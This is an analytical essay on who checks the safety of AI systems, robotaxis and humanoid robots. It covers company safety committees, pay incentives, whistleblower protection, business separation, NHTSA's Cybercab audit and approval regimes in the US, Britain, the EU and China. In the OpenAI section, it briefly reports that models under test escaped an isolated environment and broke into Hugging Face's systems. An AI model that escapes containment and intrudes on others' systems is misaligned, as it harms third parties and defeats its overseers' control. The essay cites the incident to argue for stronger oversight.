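OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has tried a stronger arrangement. Its Safety and Security Committee consists of directors, not managers, and its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, it gave the committee and the full board the authority to delay a release until they had dealt with any safety concerns. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview published by Fortune (2025), that the committee looks beyond catastrophes to "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which could include a chatbot that harms people's mental health.

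The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change with conditions. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the business. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

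Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, reports this testimony and calls it encouraging, but says it lacks details about when and why the committee used its powers.

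The group also doubts that the committee has enough independence or staff. Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The committee's members work part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have dedicated oversight staff. The nonprofit owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that hurt the share price would reduce the money available for its charitable work. The duty to ignore shareholders' interests is supposed to prevent this from affecting safety decisions, but outsiders can't see whether it does.

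Committees like this can stop only the releases they hear about. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that chief executive Sam Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said no when lawyers asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth. That board was separate from Kolter's committee, but an executive who could decide which products needed a review could bypass any reviewer.

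Danger can also arise before a release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain says it is unknown whether the committee had heard about earlier failures to contain the models. A veto over releases would not have prevented the break-in, or the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving test car. A robot maker's safety committee would therefore need power over tests near people as well as over sales.

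Managers sometimes hold back a product without being forced to. OpenAI delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems said. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers had voiced security concerns. The delay counts in favour of trusting internal decisions, though OpenAI announced it two months after the Hugging Face disclosure and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

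Boeing's experience is less encouraging. Its board created an aerospace safety committee in August 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The committee may have prevented other accidents, but after more than four years it had not fixed the factory's controls on this kind of work.

### Pay that depends on safety

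A company can leave safety decisions with the same people but change what it rewards them for. Boeing tried this after the panel blew out. Until then, financial results had counted for 75% of the score that set annual bonuses, and operational goals such as safety and quality had made up the other 25%. In March 2024, Boeing raised the weight of safety and quality to 60% in its commercial aircraft division. The defence and services divisions kept 75% for financial results and gave the other 25% entirely to safety and quality.

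Nobody can say how much safer this has made Boeing's aircraft, because the company also changed its chief executive, training and inspections, and the aviation regulator limited how many 737s it could build. A fall in defects after 2024 could come from any of these changes. The old bonus plan is more informative, because it already gave safety some weight when the bolts went missing.

Safety bonuses can also fail if they are tied to a poor measure of safety. Transocean, the owner of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010 and told shareholders that it had been the company's best year for safety, even though eleven people had died when the rig exploded that April. The bonus formula used the rate and potential severity of incidents across the whole company, and those figures were good. After a public outcry, the executives donated the bonuses to a fund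 for the victims' families.

Robotaxi companies would face the same difficulty. Fatal crashes are too rare to base a yearly target on. Minor collisions are a poor measure of the risk of death, and a target for them would give employees a reason not to report collisions. A bonus could instead depend on whether the company had followed its own release rules. An outside auditor could check that within the year, and a manager who skipped a test would lose money even if no one was hurt.

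The amount of pay tied to safety matters as much as the measure used. Suppose an engineer can earn a $100,000 annual bonus, 60% of it tied to safety, and holds $3 million in options that become worthless if the launch is late. Missing the safety target would cost the engineer $60,000, one-fiftieth of the loss from a late launch. Boeing's percentages would do little to make this engineer put safety ahead of the launch date. Cancelling the options after a serious safety failure would come closer to balancing the two incentives, provided the engineer could not sell the shares in the meantime.

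### Employees who report a danger

Reviewers and directors depend on what the company tells them, and employees often know more. Aurora lets any employee report a problem that might justify grounding its fleet, and promises not to punish them for it. Managers can change this company policy, but American law gives workers in the vehicle industry firmer protection.

Since 2012, federal law has barred vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealers from punishing employees for reporting safety defects. In 2015, Congress added a financial reward. A person whose original information leads NHTSA to collect more than $1 million in penalties can receive between 10% and 30% of the money. If the company has an internal reporting system that protects employees, they must normally use it first, unless they have good reason to expect retaliation.

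NHTSA made its first whistleblower award in November 2021, paying more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea who had flown to Washington in 2016 to report that the company was mishandling engine defects. Hyundai fired him that year. His information helped NHTSA reach settlements with Hyundai and Kia over late recalls of more than a million vehicles, and he received the maximum 30% of the cash they paid. But he waited five years for the money, and NHTSA did not issue final rules for the programme until December 2024.

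Evidence from financial fraud suggests that rewards encourage employees to expose wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where people who report fraud against government programmes can claim part of the money recovered, but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

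The vehicle programme works less well for a danger that has not yet led to a penalty. There is no federal standard for automated driving, so an engineer who thinks a robotaxi is being launched too early may have no clear breach to report. The reward can also be small. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and an employee who had exposed them could have received between $150,000 and $450,000, perhaps less than the value of a senior engineer's shares.

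Workers who build humanoids have much less protection. A humanoid is not a motor vehicle, so the programme would not have covered Robert Gruendel's warnings at Figure AI and would not cover a Tesla employee who reported a defect in Optimus. If the company sells the robot for home use, a 2008 consumer product law forbids retaliation but offers no reward. Employees who build robots for factories and warehouses can use the general workplace safety law, but they have only 30 days to complain of retaliation and cannot sue under it themselves. State law may help more. California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, even if they tell only a manager.

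California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to manage serious safety risks at companies that train the largest AI models. It protects them when they report catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If an AI model made a robot crush one worker's hand, the injury would fall far short of that threshold. SB 53 also offers no rewards for reporting.

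Extending the vehicle programme to robots would be a modest reform, but the programme could pay rewards only from penalties. A regulator would therefore first need safety rules for humanoids and the power to impose large fines for breaking them.

### Breaking companies up

Structural separation goes furthest, because it forbids one company to own two lines of business. Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, argued for it in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). Amazon, for example, sells its own goods on the online marketplace it runs, so it can study rival sellers' data and decide how prominently their products appear. A regulator could order Amazon to treat all sellers fairly, but would have to spot each breach inside systems that only Amazon fully understands. Checking who owns a company is much easier than checking how it behaves, and a company that has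 left the second business no longer has a reason to favour it.

The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman apply similar reasoning to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few companies dominate some of these layers and compete in others, where they can favour their own products. Separation is one of several remedies the paper takes from the regulation of railways, banks and telephone networks. It might, for instance, bar a large cloud company from making AI models.

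Both works are mainly concerned with competition and concentrated economic power. Neither proposes separating AI developers from robot makers to prevent injuries, and nobody else seems to have developed such a proposal. Their argument doesn't transfer easily to robot safety. If Amazon stopped selling its own goods, it would have no reason to favour them. But if Tesla had to buy the AI for Optimus from another company, both companies would still earn more by launching early. Aurora does not build trucks, yet its own managers still decide when its self-driving system is ready.

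Separating the company that builds a vehicle from the one that operates it might do more, because the operator of a robotaxi service would then be a customer who could refuse an unsafe car. Congress required a similar separation in aviation in 1934, when it barred companies with airmail contracts from having ties to aircraft manufacturers. A group that built aircraft and engines and also ran an airline split into three companies, among them Boeing and United Airlines. Congress was worried about collusion over the contracts, not about crashes, and so much else in aviation changed over the following years that the split's effect on safety can't be isolated.

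### The record of earlier separations

Separating auditing from consulting is a closer parallel to safety review. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so a strict audit could have cost Andersen more than the audit fee. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

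Research on whether consulting had corrupted audits gave mixed results. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies buying more non-audit services from their auditor were more likely to meet or narrowly beat profit forecasts, a possible sign of manipulated accounts. But DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less willing to warn that a struggling client might fail. Companies still pay their own auditors, but the 2002 law also created a new regulator and moved hiring from managers to independent directors, so any later improvement can't be credited to the ban alone.

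Evidence from banking suggests that combined businesses don't always abuse their position. In 1933, the Glass-Steagall Act separated ordinary banks from banks that sell new shares and bonds to investors, partly because people suspected that banks had sold the public bad securities to get their own loans repaid. Kroszner and Rajan (1994) compared securities sold before the Act and found that those from ordinary banks defaulted less often than similar ones from specialist investment banks. Investors knew about the conflict of interest, and banks had a reputation to protect.

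In a second study, published in 1997, the same economists found that investors paid less for securities sold by a bank's internal department than for those sold by a separately incorporated affiliate, even though the departments' securities seemed to be of higher quality. Banks gradually moved towards using affiliates. This suggests that a company can gain from separating its conflicting activities even when no law requires it, if its customers can see the separation and care about it. Passengers choosing a robotaxi probably know less about the company's structure than investors buying bonds knew about their bank's, and pedestrians aren't customers.

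Britain has tried an arrangement between an internal department and a break-up. Its accounting regulator asked the four largest firms to run their audit businesses separately from their other businesses by June 2024, with their own oversight boards and with auditors' pay tied to the audit business. A robot maker could similarly give its safety reviewers a protected budget, a board with a majority of outsiders, and pay that does not depend on sales or the share price. This would go beyond level I3 because the chief executive would no longer control the reviewers' careers, but engineers and reviewers would still work for the same company.

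Companies also find ways around rules that separate their businesses. In 1906, Congress barred American railways from carrying most goods they had produced, to stop them favouring their own coal over other producers'. Three years later, the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a company in which it owned shares. A rule separating AI businesses from robot businesses would have to cover shareholdings, exclusive contracts and shared executives, such as Elon Musk at Tesla and SpaceX.

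### Faults where software meets hardware

The main safety objection to a break-up is that some faults involve both companies' products. A humanoid robot might drop a box on someone because a worn motor weakened its grip and the AI did not adjust for it. The AI developer could blame the motor, and the robot maker could blame the software for not detecting the wear. A company that makes both avoids this dispute, which is part of the economic case for integration.

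In Uber's test car, Volvo's emergency braking and Uber's software could not work together, so Uber's design switched Volvo's system off. The two companies solved the problem only after a death. Aurora tries to avoid such problems by working with truck makers to develop the technical requirements and connections between its system and their trucks. This work requires the companies to share designs and test results, and the more closely they work together, the less likely either is to act as an outside check on the other.

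A law could keep responsibility clear by making one company answerable for the complete machine, whoever supplied the parts. That company would need full access to its supplier's software and test records, and the right to refuse an update. Because it would also sell the robot, it would still need a reviewer who gains nothing from the sale.

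## Government approval of vehicles and robots compared with self-certification

Government approval could provide the independent reviewer that companies find hard to create for themselves, because the officials who approve a car earn nothing from selling it. European countries require this approval before a car goes on sale. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own cars, and a manufacturer and its regulator can then read the rules differently, as happened with Tesla's Cybercab.

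### The Cybercab audit

American vehicle standards assume that a person is driving. The brake standard, for example, requires a foot control (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). The Cybercab has no pedals, steering wheel or mirrors, but Tesla certified that it meets all applicable federal standards. A lot may depend on which standards count as "applicable". In *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, Lambert (2026) expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car that drives itself.

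NHTSA opened its audit, AQ26002, on 3 September 2026, the day commercial service began. The audit covers about 1,000 cars and examines the process and data behind Tesla's certificate, including how much Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards didn't apply. An audit query is a request for information, and opening one doesn't stop a company from selling a car or carrying passengers in it.

A week later, NHTSA issued a Special Order, a legal demand with 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath. Lambert puts the maximum penalty for failing to answer fully and truthfully at $139 million, less than a fifth of Tesla's third-quarter profit. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. If it had, removing them afterwards might break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

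Tesla asked for eight extra weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Rivers reports that Tesla answered but declared the whole file confidential in a one-sentence public filing. NHTSA can therefore check Tesla's reasoning, but passengers and outside experts can't. No decision had become public by early November.

If NHTSA decides that the Cybercab violates a standard, it can order a recall, and the law forbids selling vehicles that don't comply. A recall and a ban on sales would probably cost Tesla much more than a fine, because the Cybercab has no brake pedal and Tesla couldn't add one with a software update.

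But the rules may change first. In June 2026, the government proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars built only for automated driving (Popa, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The proposal is one of eight revisions that NHTSA has begun, and the existing standards stay in force until the agency finishes them (Xinhua, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*, 2026). Tesla may therefore have broken a rule that its regulator considers outdated, and the lack of a pedal may never hurt anyone.

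The episode shows more about how Tesla treats an unclear rule. Zoox faced the same standards and asked for an exemption, which normally covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year and requires evidence that the car is as safe as one that complies. Tesla decided for itself that it didn't need an exemption. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, thinks the audit probably means the agency is "super frustrated with Tesla", because the agency had made clear in the Zoox case that it expected companies to apply for exemptions (Bode, 2026).

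### The school-zone petition

The audit concerns the Cybercab's equipment, so a decision in Tesla's favour would not mean the car drives well. Another case, DP26010, concerns driving. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis, both Cybercabs and Model Ys, break the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as evidence and no crashes or injuries.

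Anyone can send NHTSA a petition like this. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reports that the agency opened the case on 9 October to consider the request for a full investigation and had not decided by mid-October. The law requires a decision within 120 days of the filing, which would be 21 January 2027, but the agency has often missed that deadline. The three videos show that an outsider can raise a problem before a child is hurt, as long as the mistake is visible from the street, but they can't show how often the cars speed.

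In late 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars had failed to stop for school buses, and the NTSB opened its own investigation a few months later. Waymo's low overall crash rate had not revealed this fault. The school district in Austin reported that violations continued after Waymo updated its software, and Waymo later issued a software recall. In this kind of recall, the company that missed the fault also writes the fix and decides whether it works.

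### The case for self-certification

In 2016, NHTSA was considering whether to require its approval before automated vehicles could be sold. Hagemann (2016) opposed this in *Public Interest Comment*, on behalf of the Niskanen Center, then a libertarian policy group in Washington. Hagemann argued mainly that delay would lead to more deaths. He cited an estimate that officials had spent eight years and 200,000 hours approving the Boeing 787 airliner, and that over a quarter of a million people would die on American roads in the same time.

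That comparison would be fair only if automated cars could have prevented every death from the first day. The harm from a delay depends on how far the cars would have driven. At the average American death rate, only three or four people would have died if humans had driven Waymo's 271 million driverless miles. By Waymo's own comparison, though, its cars also avoided about 840 crashes with injuries, so keeping them off the road would have done substantial harm. Holding back a small fleet also delays its growth.

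Hagemann's point about expertise is harder to answer. NHTSA had little experience examining software, and it admitted that it would at first have no objective tests for automated cars. If officials can't tell a good safety argument from a bad one, requiring their approval delays products without making them safer. Large companies can afford to wait, but a start-up may run out of money before it gets approval.

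Hagemann also argued that NHTSA can already order a recall if software proves dangerous. With self-certification, makers of cars that receive over-the-air updates can also fix a fault as soon as they have a repair. If every update needed approval, cars might keep driving with a known fault while officials reviewed the update.

### The case against it

In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), Koopman told Congress that recalls often come only after significant harm. He warned that frequent software updates would overwhelm NHTSA's ability to manage safety through recalls, and that companies had a huge incentive to cut corners and hope to stay lucky until the next round of funding.

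Koopman wanted a law requiring companies to certify that they follow their own industry's safety standards, including ISO 26262 and UL 4600. The government would not have to approve each car. Manufacturers would still sign their own certificates, but the certificates would have to cover the driving software, and a false one would break the law. Koopman and Hagemann both accept self-certification, but they disagree about whether companies should have to certify anything about how the car drives.

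Others object to self-certification itself. Mihelic (2026), in *Manufacturer self-certification of AVs*, points out that American truck drivers need regular medical examinations from a qualified outsider, and asks why manufacturers should be allowed to certify their own computers to drive trucks. Mihelic writes that the usual answer is that the technology is secret and only its maker understands it. That may be true, but it also gives outsiders a reason to worry. After problems with self-certified electronic devices that log truck drivers' hours, the government decided to require an authorised third party to certify future devices.

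### What Congress has done

A bill called the SELF DRIVE Act would create a federal requirement for companies to write a safety case. They would submit it to NHTSA but could certify it themselves, Smart Cities Dive reports. In return, states could not ban an automated vehicle if its maker had developed a safety case that met the law's requirements, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

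That would be a poor exchange if nobody competent read the safety case. A state regulator took Cruise's cars off the road in 2023, while the federal agency could only investigate and negotiate a recall. The bill might still let a state suspend a permit after a crash, but it would make it harder for the state to keep a vehicle of doubtful safety off its roads beforehand. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Congress that the center had "grave concerns" about the federal powers in the bill (Brooks, 2026). An industry group that represents Waymo supports the bill, and unions have resisted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

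A House subcommittee passed the bill 12 to 11 in February 2026, and as of June there had been no later action on it (Congress Docket, 2026). Driverless trucks have had more support. In May, a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a highway bill containing the first national framework for automated vehicles (Office of Rep. Vince Fong, *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*, 2026). The framework covers commercial trucks and includes a safety case (Holland & Knight, 2026).

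The House postponed its vote on the highway bill until after the August recess, although the existing law would expire on 30 September (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December, so federal law still doesn't require a company to keep a safety case. The administration is also working on rules for how driverless cars behave on the road, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July. Such rules could fill the largest gap in the present system without changing who certifies the vehicles.

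### How Britain will approve self-driving vehicles

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government decides whether a vehicle can be released, but the company remains responsible for how the vehicle drives.

1. The vehicle needs type approval, as other new cars do.
2. The transport secretary must then authorise it as self-driving, after deciding that it can drive safely and legally without a human watching the road.
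3. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for the way the vehicle drives. It must have a good reputation, enough money and the ability to meet its duties for as long as the vehicle remains authorised.
4. If nobody in the vehicle is ready to take over, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee its journeys. Taxi and bus services can also apply for a special passenger permit.
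5. After launch, the government can demand information, fine the company, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

The Act also settles how safe the vehicle has to be, which American law leaves to each company. The government must write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter test than beating the average driver.

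Under this British law, a company commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the authorities or gives them false information, and the penalties rise if someone dies or is seriously injured. If Cruise had left the dragging out of a report in Britain, it would have risked prosecution for the omission itself, and prosecutors would not have had to show that it meant to influence an investigation.

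Government inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes, not to assign blame, much as the NTSB investigated the death of Elaine Herzberg. But the transport secretary both appoints the inspectors and authorises the vehicles, so an inspector who traced a crash to a careless approval would be criticising the minister who appointed them. The NTSB, by contrast, is separate from the department that regulates American cars.

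It is too early to judge how well the Act works. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to put the whole system into effect in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots before then.

### European and United Nations rules

In the European Union, a manufacturer applies for type approval from an authority in a member state of its choice. A test organisation, known as a technical service, examines the vehicle and reports to the authority. If the authority approves the design, the manufacturer can sell the vehicle throughout the EU, and must show that the cars leaving the factory match the approved design.

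The EU has had separate rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The approval authority audits how the company manages safety, assesses its safety argument and simulations, and has the vehicle tested on a track and on public roads. The company must also report on safety after launch. The rules cover vehicles on fixed routes or in defined areas, trips between hubs, and automated parking. When the EU introduced the rules, it limited approvals to 1,500 cars of each type a year, which limited the harm a mistaken approval could do.

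The European rules suggest one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible safety target. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, about a quarter of the American rate. A fleet would have to drive 900 million miles without a death to demonstrate this with 95% confidence, so European officials can't measure it before approving a vehicle, just as American companies can't before certifying one. Both rely on simulations and near misses, but in Europe someone outside the company has to find that evidence convincing.

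Britain, Japan and the EU countries belong to a United Nations agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals of vehicle systems. The United States does not belong to it. One regulation under the agreement covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways, at first only up to 60 km/h (37 mph) and later up to 130 km/h. The UN has also been developing a regulation for automated driving in general, based on a safety case and an audit of the company.

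Some conflicts of interest remain under government approval. European manufacturers choose the country where they apply and usually pay for the testing, much as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid their pollution auditors. An authority or test organisation known for strictness could therefore lose business. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests in Europe and the United States with software that recognised the test and cleaned up the exhaust only while it lasted. US emissions rules, unlike US safety rules, require approval before sale. Independent road tests by American researchers led to the discovery of the software.

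The EU responded with a law that took effect in 2020. It requires national authorities to check cars already on sale, and it allows the European Commission to order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. These checks resemble the surprise measurements in Gujarat, though manufacturers still choose where to apply for approval.

### Boeing and delegated certification

American aviation combines government approval with checking by the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each aircraft design, but lets some Boeing employees do much of the work on its behalf, an arrangement called delegated certification. Boeing pays these employees, but their duty in this role is to the FAA. Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had about 1,500 of them, supervised by an FAA office of about 45 people.

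The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Two aircraft crashed this way, in October 2018 and March 2019.

Boeing had commercial reasons to play down the MCAS software. It was rushing to match a new Airbus, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. That training might have been necessary if MCAS had looked new and important. Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials responsible agreed without knowing that Boeing had made the software more powerful. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

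The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a 2012 simulator test, and had described the result as catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, and none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

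The survey measured what people felt, and the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report. In January 2020, an expert panel appointed by the transport secretary had judged the delegation system effective and doubted that more direct FAA involvement would have made the MAX safer. American passenger airlines also went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person, while delegation was in use.

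These findings are compatible. Delegation can work well for ordinary components, where the tests are familiar and officials know what to ask about. It works least well for new systems whose dangers only the manufacturer's employees understand, which include most of the AI in robotaxis and humanoid robots.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it at companies like Boeing, forbids managers from interfering with them, and requires manufacturers to tell the agency more about safety-critical systems. In February 2024, another expert panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising the unit where these employees work, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings.

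Boeing's case is a strong argument against trusting a manufacturer's employees to check its products on the government's behalf, but it gives little support to self-certification. The FAA approved the MAX partly because Boeing withheld information from it, and American rules for driving software don't even require a carmaker to give a regulator that kind of information before launch.

### Which robots need an outside assessor

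From 20 January 2027, humanoid robots will come under a European law called the Machinery Regulation. For most machines, it lets the manufacturer assess the product and declare that it complies. It requires an outside assessor for a short list of machines, including those in which a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function.

Suppose a humanoid uses a neural network to walk and pick up boxes, but a conventional laser scanner stops it when someone comes close. Its maker could probably certify it without an outside assessor. If the neural network had to recognise the person and stop the robot, an outside assessor would have to check that system. The rule gives makers a reason to keep safety functions simple and separate from the AI, which is often good engineering. But it may leave a gap, because a humanoid can injure someone by dropping a load or losing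 its balance even if its official safety system works. Lawyers may also argue over whether a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory counts as "self-evolving".

The technical standards for humanoid and legged robots are not ready. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide that examined five relevant ISO texts, none of which had been published when the guide was written. The most relevant to factories is ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Older standards did not have to address the risk of a robot losing its balance. Cutting the power usually makes a fixed robot arm safe, but a walking robot without power falls over, possibly onto someone nearby.

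European law normally presumes that a machine complies if it follows an officially recognised standard. If no such standard covers a humanoid robot, its maker has to build its own case that the robot is safe, and an outside assessor has no agreed test to apply. The same robot may also fall under different standards in a factory and a care home, so no one can say whether it complies until the buyer has decided exactly how to use it.

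The United States does not approve humanoid robots before sale. Peggy Johnson, the chief executive of Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid for warehouses, has asked American politicians to keep standards voluntary and led by industry. Le Fil Robotique observes that she is not neutral, because Agility would benefit from rules that suit its business.

### China's plan and who writes the rules

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots and gave the public from 3 to 9 December to comment. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) describes one on ethics, which would forbid robots to encourage emotional dependence and require them to ask before intimate contact. Each robot would also carry a tamper-proof identifier so investigators could trace an ethics incident to whoever was responsible.

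The other eight, which include mechanical safety, electrical safety and data recording, matter more for injuries. A rule on data recording might help the victim of an accident in a private home if it gave investigators access to the recordings. But these standards are only planned, and under a mandatory standard China could still either require approval by a laboratory or let makers declare that they comply.

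Three of China's largest humanoid makers, Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech, are reportedly helping to draft the ethics standard. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026) attributes this to the ministry, citing CNN. It is unclear whether they are also helping to draft the mechanical safety standard, where the conflict of interest would be more serious. A limit on how hard a robot may hit someone could force a maker to redesign its motors, so the makers would have a reason to propose one that their current robots already meet.

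The argument for letting companies help write the rules is that nobody else knows enough. Outsiders have had little chance to study how humanoid robots fall, or how their grip weakens after a year of work. An official who guessed might set a limit that banned harmless robots and allowed dangerous ones. Companies everywhere help write technical standards for this reason. Koopman was UL 4600's main author and has worked with carmakers, but the standard is still stricter than many companies would like.

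Makers' expertise is a good reason to include them when safety limits are drafted, but they don't need to decide the result. They can supply measurements while people who gain nothing from sales choose the acceptable level of injury. Hospital data and experiments on how much force a hand or skull can withstand may be more useful for that choice than knowledge of motors. Publishing the makers' test data with a draft would let others check whether a proposed limit merely describes current products, though a week is very little time to do so.

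Large makers may also prefer strict rules if those rules exclude their competitors. A requirement for expensive testing would be easier for Unitree to meet than for a new company, even if it made no robot safer. This was one of Hagemann's objections to government approval, and it applies equally to standards that established companies help to write.

### When the government has a conflict of interest

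Officials can also have reasons other than safety to approve a product. The Chinese ministry that is writing the humanoid rules also promotes the industry, which built more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. In the United States, NHTSA is part of the transport department, which has said it wants to "unleash innovation by removing unnecessary regulatory barriers" (Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*). An official who expects to work for a carmaker later may also hesitate to antagonize it.

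Elon Musk had a more direct conflict of interest in early 2025, when he was advising President Trump and leading a campaign to cut the federal workforce while NHTSA was investigating Tesla. In February, the agency dismissed about 30 of its roughly 800 employees, and the Financial Times reported that many had worked in the small office that deals with automated vehicles. Reuters later reported that voluntary departures were reducing the agency from 772 employees to about 555.

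Officials said the February dismissals were part of a government-wide cut to probationary employees. NHTSA said it had kept safety-critical posts and was still considerably larger than when the previous administration took office. The automated vehicle office dated only from 2023, so it had many recent hires, and a cut aimed at new employees would have affected it heavily even if nobody had been thinking about Tesla. The press reports did not establish that Musk had chosen whom to dismiss.

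Even so, a man whose company was under investigation had influence over the size of the agency investigating it. By the definition used in medicine, that was a conflict of interest whether or not he used his influence. The case also shows that giving NHTSA the power to approve robotaxis would not guarantee independent decisions, because a company with enough political influence could try to weaken the agency or speed up its decisions.

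NHTSA's later actions do not suggest that it was protecting Tesla. It opened the Cybercab audit within hours of the launch, more than a year after Musk left his government role, and followed it with questions to be answered under oath. The agency's loss of expertise may last longer than any political pressure. Judging a certificate for a car without a brake pedal mostly takes lawyers and brake engineers, but the rules being developed for how driverless cars behave will require people who understand the software. A company that builds robotaxis can pay those people much more than NHTSA can.

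## Whether lawsuits and insurance make companies pay for harm

If a regulator doesn't stop an unsafe machine before release, the main pressure left on its maker is the money the company may owe afterwards. In the economic models, a company fixes a hazard only if it expects to pay for enough of the harm. One example of this liability is the $243 million verdict against Tesla over a crash in Florida.

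### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, switched on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

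McGee admitted he hadn't been looking. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Tesla's manual said automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet drivers could switch it on elsewhere. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor sounded a warning. In three months McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, often parking briefly so he could turn Autopilot back on. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict him.

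After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla confine Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. Tesla could have done this by geofencing, which uses a car's location to decide where a feature works. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla left Autopilot unrestricted to collect more driving data. Judge Beth Bloom, who was deciding only what the jury could consider, ruled that a jury could find Tesla had acted recklessly "for the sake of developing their product and maximizing profit".

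### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm. Compensatory damages pay for the victims' losses, and punitive damages punish the defendant and deter others.

| Award | Set by the jury | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
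| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

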